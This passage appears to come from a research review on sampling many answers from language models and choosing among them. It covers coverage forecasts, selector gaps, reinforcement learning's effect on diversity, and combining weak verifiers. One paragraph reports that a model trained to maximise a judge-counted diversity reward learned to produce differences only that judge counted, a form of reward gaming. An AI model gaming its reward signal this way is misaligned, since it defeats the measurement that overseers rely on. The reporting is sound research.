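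Forecasts of coverage are much more accurate when they allow for differences in difficulty between problems. In these same data, the Llama model's 27% average success on MATH would suggest 96% coverage in ten tries if every problem were equally hard, but measured coverage was 61%. Iyengar traces the error to 44 of the 128 problems, which the model almost never solved. Even if ten tries had solved all the others, coverage would have been 66%. Two methods that allow for these differences used 32 attempts per problem on MATH and CodeContests to predict coverage for pools of up to 8,192. Iyengar's method had an average error of 3.3 percentage points, and a fitted power law did slightly better, at 2.6.

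Stronger systems also leave some problems unsolved. Iyengar examined 175 agent systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. No system resolved 26 of the issues, and 67 issues were each resolved by fewer than 5% of the systems. These are different systems rather than repeated draws from one, so a single model's weaknesses don't explain the failures, although faulty tests may explain some of them.

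### Where real selectors stop improving

GSM8K and MATH have no automatic checker, so Brown and colleagues tried three selectors that work without the official answers. One chose the most common final answer, one chose the answer a reward model scored highest, and one chose by a vote weighted by those scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples.

For the smaller Llama model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy with the selector that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The generation shortfall therefore fell from 17.1 points to 1.6, while the selection gap grew from 42.4 points to 57.0.

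Brown and colleagues checked whether the model had reached its rare correct answers through unsound reasoning. They read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and found it sound in 96. For problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, it was sound in 11 of 15. The pools therefore usually contained evidence that a better selector could have used.

Voting does not use that evidence and converges on the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Bay and Yearick measured the resulting loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, the smaller Llama model's coverage reached 100%, while voting accuracy levelled off at 87%. They also analysed 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems from an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. Coverage reached 88%, but voting accuracy had almost stopped improving by 64 draws, at 45%.

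The vote does better than a strict majority rule would. The 1B model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet the right answer was the most common one on 45%. On the 25% that make up the difference, the model was usually wrong, but its errors were split among different answers. For example, a right answer with a probability of 0.3 wins if ten wrong answers each have a probability of 0.07. Repeating the exercise wouldn't help the vote much, because the model's success rate on each problem barely changed across five separate sessions.

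### Choosing clicks and robot movements

The same pattern appears when the candidates are actions. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read a screenshot and an instruction and return the point to click. A click is correct if it lands inside the intended button or other element. For each of four models, the study compared the default click with a pool of eight sampled clicks on 500 items from each of five benchmarks.

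Always picking the best of the eight clicks raised average accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points, depending on the model. Clicks rarely coincide, so the real selector chose the click with the smallest total distance to the others instead of taking a vote. This changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points.

The choice of selector matters only when a pool contains both right and wrong clicks, as 23.1% of pools did. When the default click missed but the pool contained a correct one, often only one or two of the eight clicks were correct, so the most central click usually belonged to a cluster of wrong ones. When correct clicks are common, the default click is usually right, which leaves little to gain. The experiment shows that agreement is a poor guide to rare correct actions. Because this selector does not use the screen's contents, the experiment does not show whether a better judge would also fail.

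Robot experiments give some evidence that a better judge can succeed. A robot policy typically produces a short sequence of movements, executes it, looks again and produces the next. In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the policy fixed, sampled several sequences at each step, and used a small verifier to choose one. They trained the verifier on recorded attempts with known outcomes, giving extra weight to moments when the policy's proposals differed most, such as just before a grasp.

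The table shows success rates on simulated kitchen tasks for two policies, with 16 candidates per step.

| How the robot chose its movements | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 32.2% | 43.1% |
| Random pick from 16 | 33.0% | 44.1% |
| Verifier with equal weights in training | 34.9% | 50.6% |
| Verifier with extra weight on divergent moments | 38.1% | 54.7% |

A random pick from 16 draws is effectively a single draw, so its gain is near zero, as expected. The rest of the improvement comes from judging the candidates. On a real robot arm, choosing among 16 candidates with the full method raised successes from 56 to 69 in 96 attempts. With the equally weighted verifier, the arm succeeded 63 times. A difference of six successes could easily be chance, so the simulations are better evidence that the weighting helps.

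Park and colleagues also tested a selector that picks the candidate from the densest cluster, another form of agreement. On long simulated tasks with 32 candidates, it did slightly worse than a single sample for the weaker policy (82.3% against 83.5%) but better for the stronger one (95.7% against 93.5%). Agreement can therefore help when the generator is already good. Their trained verifier did better than the cluster selector with both policies, reaching 89.3% for the weaker and 97.5% for the stronger.

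What a perfect selector would achieve here is hard to estimate, because the value of a movement usually depends on what the robot does next. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), which studies agents that carry out household tasks, has no official record of which actions are correct. It therefore uses a language model, OpenAI's o3, to judge whether any candidate is right, and concludes that the pool very probably contains a correct action.

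Coverage measured by a fallible judge can be too high, and it can rise with pool size even when the generator never produces a good action. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad actions, independently of one another, it will accept at least one action in about 40% of pools of ten bad actions, and this share approaches 100% as the pools grow.

*RoboMonkey* (2025) uses recorded demonstrations as its standard instead. The system samples a few actions from the policy, fits a normal distribution to their movements and rotations, and decides by majority vote whether the gripper should open or close. It can then draw many more candidates from the fitted distribution with very little computation, and a trained verifier picks one. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, RoboMonkey's action error falls with the number of samples along the same type of curve that Brown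 and colleagues fitted to coverage. But the verifier is trained on comparisons that always favor the action closer to the demonstrated one, so a good movement that differs from the demonstration is treated as a bad one.

### Choosing among whole runs

An agent that works on a computer can also attempt the whole task several times and let a judge choose among the results. It is easier to tell whether a whole attempt succeeded than whether a single movement did, and researchers can measure the ceiling directly.

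Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, did this on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in office programs, browsers and other software. Each run starts from an identical copy of a virtual computer. A model compares the screenshots before and after every action and writes down what changed. A second model then compares the accounts of all the runs and picks one run.

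When GPT-5 generated the runs, a single run succeeded on 62.6% of tasks. With four runs, the judge's choice succeeded on 66.5%, while a perfect selector would have reached 74.7%. For the weaker GPT-5 Mini, the corresponding figures were 49.8%, 57.0% and 68.2%. With Claude Opus 4.5, a perfect selector would have reached 74.5%, almost the same as with GPT-5, but the judge's choice succeeded on 69.9%, probably because more of Opus's runs succeeded on the tasks it could do, which made a successful run easier to pick.

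Increasing the pool from four GPT-5 runs to ten raised the achieved score to 69.9%. The ten runs included both successes and failures on 159 of the 361 tasks, and on these the judge picked a success 78.4% of the time. These figures imply a ceiling of about 79%. The ceiling and the achieved score both rose by a few points, whereas on MATH the selectors' scores stopped improving. The judging method made a large difference with ten GPT-5 Mini runs. Comparing the runs side by side got 60.2%, while scoring each one separately got only 50.4%, barely better than a single run.

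Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* for Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% of tasks with one run. Choosing perfectly among five runs would have raised this to 92.1%, and their judge raised it to 86.5%.

The next table compares these results with those for mathematical answers. The last column shows what share of the possible gain over a single draw the real selector achieved.

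| Task and generator | Pool size | One draw | Real selector | Perfect selector | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 27% | 41.4% | 98.4% | 20% |
| MATH (500 problems), Llama 3.2 1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% | 43% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5 | 4 | 62.6% | 66.5% | 74.7% | 32% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5 Mini | 4 | 49.8% | 57.0% | 68.2% | 39% |
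| Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

In each case, the real selector achieved less than half of the possible gain. The rows can't be used to rank the selectors, because the tasks and pool sizes differ, and a larger pool raises the best result a selector could achieve.

A judge that can reject candidates also needs other candidates to choose from. Iyengar analysed runs of a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model estimating the probability that each fix was correct. With only one run per issue, rejecting every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and had no alternatives. Using no threshold worked best with one run, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

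Choosing among whole runs, unlike choosing among text answers, is practical only if the discarded runs have no lasting effects. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues could copy a virtual computer and throw away the copies. But an agent that sends an email or places an order in every run has already acted several times before the judge compares the runs. The runs also cost much more than the judging, at an average of $0.72 each, compared with $0.03 for the final comparison of ten. When the total number of steps was small, one long run did better than several short ones because the short runs stopped before they could finish the task.

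### Lucky guesses and faulty answer keys

A perfect selector that checks only final answers also counts lucky guesses as correct. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing reaches 90% coverage after eight tries and 99% after 16. Free-form numerical answers are harder to guess, but 10,000 tries give many chances to guess correctly. Lucky guesses probably account for much of Pythia-160M's 57% coverage on MATH, since many of the answers are small whole numbers.

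Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K answers, which give some idea of the problem for a better model. Six had unsound reasoning, and another three matched an official answer that was wrong. The larger Llama model never produced that wrong answer in 10,000 tries, so the scoring counted the question as solved by the weaker model but not by the stronger one.

Automatic tests can also be wrong. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the benchmark lists as correct, which makes measured coverage too low. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another, so each extra attempt had another chance to pass by luck. The overall results were similar with those issues removed.

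On OSWorld, the official scripts often accept only one way of completing a task. When people inspected the judge's choices that the scripts had marked as failures, its accuracy on the 159 mixed tasks rose from 78.4% to 92.8%. The true selection gap may therefore be much smaller than the official one. But this inspection could only raise the score, because people did not check for bad runs that the scripts had accepted.

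Even with a flawless answer key, a perfect selector is usually available only for measurement, not to users. Formal proof is the main exception among these tasks, because the Lean checker that measures coverage can also select the proof. A user with the official answer to a word problem would not need the model, and a developer fixing a new bug usually doesn't yet have the tests that would confirm the fix. A judge also shouldn't aim to recover all of the measured gap, because one that looks for sound reasoning would be right to pass over a lucky guess, even if the scoring counts the guess as a correct answer missed.

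## Model experiments: changing what generates the candidates

A new generator can produce better candidates on average while making the best candidate in a large pool worse. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a standard way to train language models for mathematics and programming, often has this effect.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In a common version of the method, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to a problem, often eight, and an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This raises the success rate of a single try, but it doesn't specifically reward being able to solve a problem once in a hundred tries.

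In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from, allowing many tries at each problem. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up as the number of tries grew and eventually overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mainly reduces the number of tries a model needs to find solutions it could already reach.

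Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They drew 512 answers per problem from a small Qwen base model and from the same model after reinforcement learning. They also tested a mixture that used the trained model with 92% probability on each try and the base model otherwise.

| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model | 92% mixture |
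|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% | 19.00% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% | 38.78% |
| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% | 61.45% |

Training nearly doubled the model's accuracy with one try, but its lead over the original model shrank to 4.6 points with 128 tries and disappeared with 256. Changing the trained model's sampling temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, did not help.

The mixture did no better at 256 tries than either the base model or the trained model alone. Only about 20 of those tries come from the base model, which solves about a third of the problems with that many. The trained model presumably solves most of those problems too.

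Training can raise accuracy while lowering coverage. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.2%. Average single-try accuracy rises from 26% to 45%. With 256 tries, the first problem is almost certain to be solved either way, but coverage on the second falls from 99% to 40%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most training effort goes to problems like the first. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for this kind of training.) If one of eight tries succeeds and the true success rate is 1/8, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its coverage, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already favors. A problem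 with a 1% success rate yields no correct answer in 92% of groups of eight. Such a group provides no training signal in standard GRPO, which compares the answers with one another, because they all have the same mark.

Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average single-try accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model failed to solve in eight tries, coverage on the harder benchmarks rose above the base model's. Much of the loss in coverage therefore seems to come from how long the training runs and which problems it uses.

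### New solutions or concentrated old ones

Chen and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that training adds no new solutions, because a fall in total coverage can hide gains on individual problems. They tracked 976 problems from three benchmarks not used in training. The base model had failed 265 of them in all 256 tries. The fully trained model solved 38 of those 265 but failed 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

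Some of these changes must be luck. A problem with a small, unchanged success rate can yield one correct answer in one batch of 256 tries and none in the next. If the rate is unchanged and two batches produce c correct answers in total, the probability that all of them fall in the later batch is roughly (1/2)^c, or 50% for one and 3% for five. Of the 38 gained problems, 21 had a single correct answer and only three had five or more. By contrast, 32 of the lost problems had at least five correct answers from the base model.

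The losses are therefore much better established than the gains. If training had changed nothing, chance gains and chance losses would have been about equally common. Chen and colleagues point out that the model solved 68 of the 265 problems at two consecutive checkpoints, which a single lucky answer can't easily explain. But the same thing would happen if the base model had been unlucky in its 256 tries. A problem with an unchanged success rate of 0.3%, for example, goes unsolved in 46% of batches of 256 tries and is solved in the other 54%.

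Sampling can show which generator solves more problems in a given number of tries. But as with the Pythia models on CodeContests, repeated failure doesn't show that the base model could never succeed. The success rate on a problem "newly solved" after training may have risen from 0.1% to 2%. Whether that counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition, but the increase makes a large difference to anyone limited to 50 tries.

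A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues complicates the dispute by suggesting that a trained model can learn useful things that don't show up in its own coverage. They had the base model write each answer, but wherever the trained model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) differed from the base model's, they used the trained model's token instead. This replaced about 4% of the tokens. The hybrid kept most of the single-try gain, at 18.98%, and solved 67.50% of the problems with 256 tries.

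The hybrid beat the trained model by 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It beat the base model by 5.9 points, but that interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7, so the advantage could be due to chance. Each try with the hybrid also takes more compute, because both models run at every token.

### Where the variety goes

Reinforcement learning is usually only the last of several training stages. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety after each stage for Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release the intermediate versions. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and used four measures: a count of distinct word sequences, the average distance between the outputs' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), an estimate of the effective number of different outputs, and a classifier that checks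 whether outputs contradict one another.

The next table shows how each stage changed the embedding measure, as a percentage of the base model's value. Fine-tuning here means imitating example answers, and preference training means learning to favor the better of two answers.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
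| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the outputs of just two other models, which may explain its steep early loss of variety. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, trained on broader data, and regained some variety. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two versions also had different starting points.

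These figures need not contradict the finding that reinforcement learning lowers coverage. Coverage at 256 tries depends on rare correct answers, and the average distance between 16 outputs is a poor guide to those. The models that skipped the earlier stages gave more varied outputs but solved only 50–61% of GSM8K's word problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think. With 16 tries, all the models solved 94–97%.

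Part of the lost variety consisted of incorrect outputs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on the programming benchmark HumanEval, 57–64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following instructions. The loss of variety still affects selection. A vote among 16 answers improved the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think had few errors to correct.

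Candidates can also become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in content. On a story-writing task, the Think model's score for distinct wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the distance between its stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

In mathematics, even embeddings can make a reworded solution look like a new method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, used a language model to judge whether two correct solutions took the same approach, and it agreed with human labels on 85% of pairs. It found an average of 2.30 approaches in 16 correct solutions from a Qwen base model with three billion parameters. The average was 1.79 after GRPO and 1.52 after a training method that also rewards varied text. The score for varied text rose late in that training, but 81% of the increase came from differences between solutions that used the same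 approach.

Coverage rose in this experiment even though the number of approaches fell. With 32 tries on a separate set of olympiad problems, it was 60.3% for the base model, 64.4% after GRPO and 65.9% with the reward for varied text. Better execution of the remaining approaches may have outweighed the loss of the others. The two measurements also used different problems, and Lee and colleagues counted approaches only on problems that the models could solve at least 16 times.

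In a more controlled test, variety did help. Lee and colleagues told models which approach to use, then built pools of equal size and equal expected single-try accuracy. Pools that covered more approaches contained a correct answer more often and gave better results when a vote or a scoring model chose the answer. The benefit depends on whether the model can carry out the alternative approaches.

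### Training for a more varied pool

Directly rewarding the number of approaches has not worked so far. Lee and colleagues used one language model to count approaches during training and another to check the result. Under three versions of the reward, the second model counted only 1.43 to 1.50 approaches per 16 correct solutions, fewer than after ordinary GRPO. The generator had learned to produce differences that only the first model counted.

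*Vector Policy Optimization*, or VPO, does not need a judge of diversity. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed it for tasks whose reward has several parts, such as the separate tests that a program must pass. Ordinary training adds the parts up with fixed weights. VPO has the model write three answers in a row, so that each can respond to the ones before it, and scores the set as follows:

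1. Draw many random sets of weights for the parts of the reward. Each set adds up to 1.
2. For each set of weights, find the score of the best of the three answers.
3. Average these best scores, and use the result as the reward for all three answers together.

Suppose the reward has two parts. Answer A scores 1 on the first part and 0 on the second, answer B does the reverse, and answer C scores 0.6 on both. With equal weights, C scores 0.6 while A and B score 0.5, so ordinary training moves toward producing C every time. Under VPO, three copies of C score 0.60, but A, B and C together score 0.76, because A or B scores higher than C when the weights favor its strong part enough. The set still includes C, so a selector using equal weights still gets 0.6.

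VPO could therefore help even when the final weights are known in advance. Ordinary training pushes the model away from a strategy that does very well on one part and badly on another, whereas VPO can keep that strategy until the model learns to fix its weaknesses. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this on four tasks: answering questions from several documents, finding routes through mazes, solving chains of clues, and calling software tools. The table gives the average score of the best of 30 candidates under the fixed weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-k training, a rival method, directly rewards the best answer in a group.

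| Task | Before training | GRPO | Best-of-k training | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from documents | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| Mazes | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| Chains of clues | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| Software tools | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on all four tasks, but its lead over best-of-k training was smaller, and it had no lead on the tool task. With pools of three, best-of-k training was ahead on every task except the chains of clues. On the mazes, the model did best without training once the pool reached ten.

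VPO can give worse results when users want a single answer. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GRPO did better with one try, and VPO overtook it only as the pool grew. VPO also gives little benefit when the parts of the reward mostly agree. On a set of general chat prompts with five closely related scores, it did no better than ordinary training.

Another method, DRY-SFT, uses no reward. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) asked a model for five solutions to each programming problem, each time showing it the earlier solutions and asking for a different one. They then fine-tuned the model to produce each of the five solutions, including the wrong ones, from the problem alone. After this training, the model's independent attempts vary in ways that previously required prompting it with its earlier solutions.

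On three programming benchmarks, DRY-SFT raised coverage with 100 tries from 85.1% to 96.0% (HumanEval+), from 74.9% to 87.4% (MBPP+), and from 50.7% to 63.2% (DS-1000). Training on five independent solutions instead changed coverage by only +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points. The gains from DRY-SFT also appeared on problems left out of training. DRY-SFT lowered single-try accuracy by about two points on the first two benchmarks and by 6.4 points on DS-1000, but it was ahead within three tries on all three.

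The trained model solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original had failed in 200 tries, even though its training included no information about which solutions were correct. Hundreds of failures are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to solve a problem, which is relevant to the dispute over reinforcement learning. The original model had already gone through post-training, so DRY-SFT may partly restore variety that earlier stages removed. Consistent with this, Fithian and colleagues found larger gains for models whose solutions were initially less varied.

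*Evolution strategies* may avoid the trade-off with single-try accuracy. They make copies of a model, add small random changes to each copy's parameters, and test the copies on the training problems. They then shift the original's parameters toward the changes that scored well. This maximizes the average score of many slightly different models, so it favors parameters that still work after small changes. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond the Best Guess* that such parameters preserve a wider range of solutions.

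Hayes and colleagues tested evolution strategies on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The evolved models had higher single-try accuracy than their base models and higher coverage up to 128 tries, the most tested. On GSM8K, they usually overtook the models trained with reinforcement learning after two tries. For the largest models, however, Hayes and colleagues compared their results with models that other groups had trained and published, so differences in the training recipes may explain part of the advantage. With more tries, coverage might also fall below the base models', since the trained model in the AIME experiment was still ahead of its base at 128 tries.

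### Mixing generators

Instead of retraining a generator, a system can fill part of the pool from a second one. If n of N tries come from model A and the rest from model B, all of them fail on a given problem with probability

(1 − p_A)^n · (1 − p_B)^(N−n),

where p_A and p_B are the two models' success rates on that problem. Iyengar proves that mixing in some of B's tries can raise average coverage only if B does better than A on the problems that A still fails. More exactly, the comparison uses the average of log(1 − p) for each model and weights each problem by (1 − p_A)^N, the chance that A fails it in all N tries.

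Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and model A solves the easy ones 50% of the time and the hard ones 1% of the time. With 100 tries per problem, it covers all the easy problems and 63% of the hard ones. Giving half the tries to model B, with rates of 40% and 0.5%, lowers coverage of the hard problems to 53%. Giving them instead to model C, with rates of 10% and 3%, raises it to 87%, though C's average accuracy is only about a quarter of A's. Model C alone would cover 95% of the hard problems.

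Real models often fail on the same problems. On MATH, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, which come from different companies. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have added about 5 points of coverage, but it added only 1.6.

A system can also send each problem to the model that seems best at it, but the possible gain from this routing is easy to overestimate. Suppose five models each have a true success rate of 5% on a problem, and a researcher draws 16 answers from each and looks for models that succeed at least 10% of the time, which requires two correct answers. Each model has a 19% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of the five passes is 65%. A perfect router would then appear to gain by choosing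 a model that passed, even though all five are equally good at the problem.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured this effect on 240 geometry problems. They trained one model five times, changing only the random seed. Choosing the version that appeared best on each problem seemed to raise the share of problems with a success rate of at least 10% by 11.3 percentage points over the best single version. They then shuffled the right and wrong marks among the five versions, separately for each problem, which removes any real specialization. The average apparent gain was still 9.6 points.

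The remaining 1.7 points could also be due to chance, although the test would have missed a true gain of five points about half the time. The bias affects forecasts of how well a chosen model will do on new tries, but not ordinary coverage, which counts correct answers in the pool.

Different training data can produce real specialists. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained one copy of the model longer on geometry and another on a broader set of visual mathematics problems, and each became better on its own kind of problem. At the same 10% standard, perfect routing appeared to gain 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 after shuffling, a difference too large to be chance. Sending each problem to the copy trained on its type still brought no benefit, because the geometry copy met the 10% standard more often on both kinds of problem. At a standard of 70% success, this routing rule gained 1.9 points, with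 a 95% interval from 0 to 4.0.

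## Model experiments: a better judge in place of a better generator

A weak generator with a good judge can sometimes match a stronger generator that gets only one try. This depends on how often the judge mistakes wrong candidates for right ones, and on whether it only picks from a finished pool or also influences what goes into it.

### When weak tests choose the program

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made an early case against this kind of substitution. In its experiments, models kept writing programs for a task until one passed a set of tests. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems that each have an original set of tests and a much fuller one. The original tests, which miss many errors, served as the judge, and the fuller tests were used to check whether the accepted programs were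 correct.

Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the fuller ones if they came from weaker models, and extra tries could not fix this. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The comparison that matters is between a single try by the strong model and an accepted program from the weak one. If

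P(strong model is correct) > P(weak model is correct | the tests accept its program),

then the weak model cannot catch up, however many programs it writes. The right-hand side is the weak model's precision ceiling. If 85% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct and the strong model is right 90% of the time, the weak model stays at 85% after a million tries. Several models in the experiment were in this position relative to GPT-4o. The cheap-model results of Brown and colleagues could not reveal such a loss, because the same tests both picked the programs and marked them.

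Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many tries are worth making when a wrong program does damage. They gave a system 1 point for returning a correct program, took away c points for a wrong one, and gave nothing if no program passed. With c = 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, even though the scoring didn't penalize extra tries. The best number was often below ten for other values of c too.

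Another try matters only for tasks on which no program has passed yet. It raises the average score only if more than c/(1 + c) of the newly accepted programs are correct, which is 80% when c = 4. Easy tasks usually yield a passing program within a few tries, so the remaining tasks are harder, and a program that passes on one of them is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for errors is large enough, the best number of tries is zero. The pattern varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the risk grew slowly with extra tries, so many more tries were worthwhile when the penalty was small.

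In 2026, Iyengar reanalysed these programs and samples from other benchmarks, and confirmed that success levels off well below coverage when the judge is imperfect. Forecasts that ignored the judge's errors were too high by 6 to 24 percentage points. But one of his results seems to point the other way. The original HumanEval tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the false-accept rate rose almost perfectly in line with the models' ability.

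Iyengar calls this a replication, but he measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, whereas the ceiling depends on the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The first share can rise as models get stronger while the second falls. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 3% of its wrong programs, about 21% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong, because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

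Iyengar also found that part of this effect depends on the type of judge. A reward model scores each answer, and the user sets the threshold for accepting it. With one fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from a large Llama model than from a small one. When he set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to adjust. With either type of judge, error rates measured on one generator are a poor guide to error rates on another.

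### Combining weak judges

The limit that Stroebl and colleagues measured depends on the tests they used, and a judge with fewer false accepts would raise it. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tried to build such a judge by combining many poor ones. Their system, Weaver, uses up to 33 reward models and language-model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Simply averaging these models' scores works badly because their success rates differ by up to 37.5 points. With plenty of official answers to learn from, a weighted combination beat the simple average by up to 11.2 points, but most users don't have those answers.

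Weaver instead estimates each judge's reliability mainly from how often the judges agree. It first turns every score into a yes or no vote and drops the least useful judges. Let t be the probability that a judge accepts a correct answer, f its false-accept rate, and π the share of candidates that are correct, which Weaver estimates from official answers to about 1% of the questions. If the judges' errors are independent, the equations behind the method imply that the votes of judges i and j have covariance

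π(1 − π)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ).

Two judges that both track correctness therefore agree more often than chance would predict. Three judges give three such equations, which is enough to find t − f for each judge if they do better than chance. Each judge's overall acceptance rate can then be used to find t and f separately. Weaver uses these estimates to weigh the votes. A yes from a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds that an answer is correct. A yes from a judge that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones raises the odds by only a fifth.

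With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% on a set of reasoning and mathematics tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had much more training for reasoning, averaged 86.7%, and GPT-4o averaged 69.0%. So on these tasks, repeated draws and better judging raised accuracy about as much as a better generator would have. Weaver scored about 14.5 points higher than Llama's first answers did. The pool ceiling is the same either way, so the selection gap shrank by the same number of points.

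This judging takes a lot of computation because every judge has to evaluate every candidate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a single small model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation used for judging by up to 99.97%.

Weaver's success doesn't carry over to every task. Iyengar used its published scores to pick among answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when selecting by the judges' yes or no verdicts. On the science questions of GPQA, choosing by highest score gave only about 43%, worse than a single judge call (46–49%).

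### When judges make the same mistakes

The assumption of independent errors often fails. In the same data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. On average, a judge accepted a wrong answer 50.7% of the time. If eight judges had erred independently at that rate, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more. Two judges that make the same mistakes agree often, so a method like Weaver's overestimates their reliability.

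On MATH-500, replacing one judge call with a majority vote over nine changed final accuracy by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. The vote raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, the judge calls disagreed more about wrong answers, and the vote cut their acceptance by a quarter. Final accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

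Improving a single judge also brings modest gains. Kwok and colleagues measured how often their judge scored a successful run on Terminal-Bench higher than a failed one. Asking the judge 16 times instead of once raised this rate from 74.7% to 77.4%. Using a finer scoring scale and combining three criteria each helped by a similar amount. The finer scale helped partly by breaking ties, since a conventional judge gave both runs the same score in 27% of comparisons.

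If a judge's errors persist, giving its score more weight amplifies them. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) multiplies each answer's probability under the generator by V^α, where V is the judge's score and α measures trust in the judge. If the logarithm of the score is off by at most δ, the relative weight of two answers can be off by a factor of up to e^(2αδ). With δ = 0.2, that factor is about 1.5 when α = 1 but 55 when α = 10.

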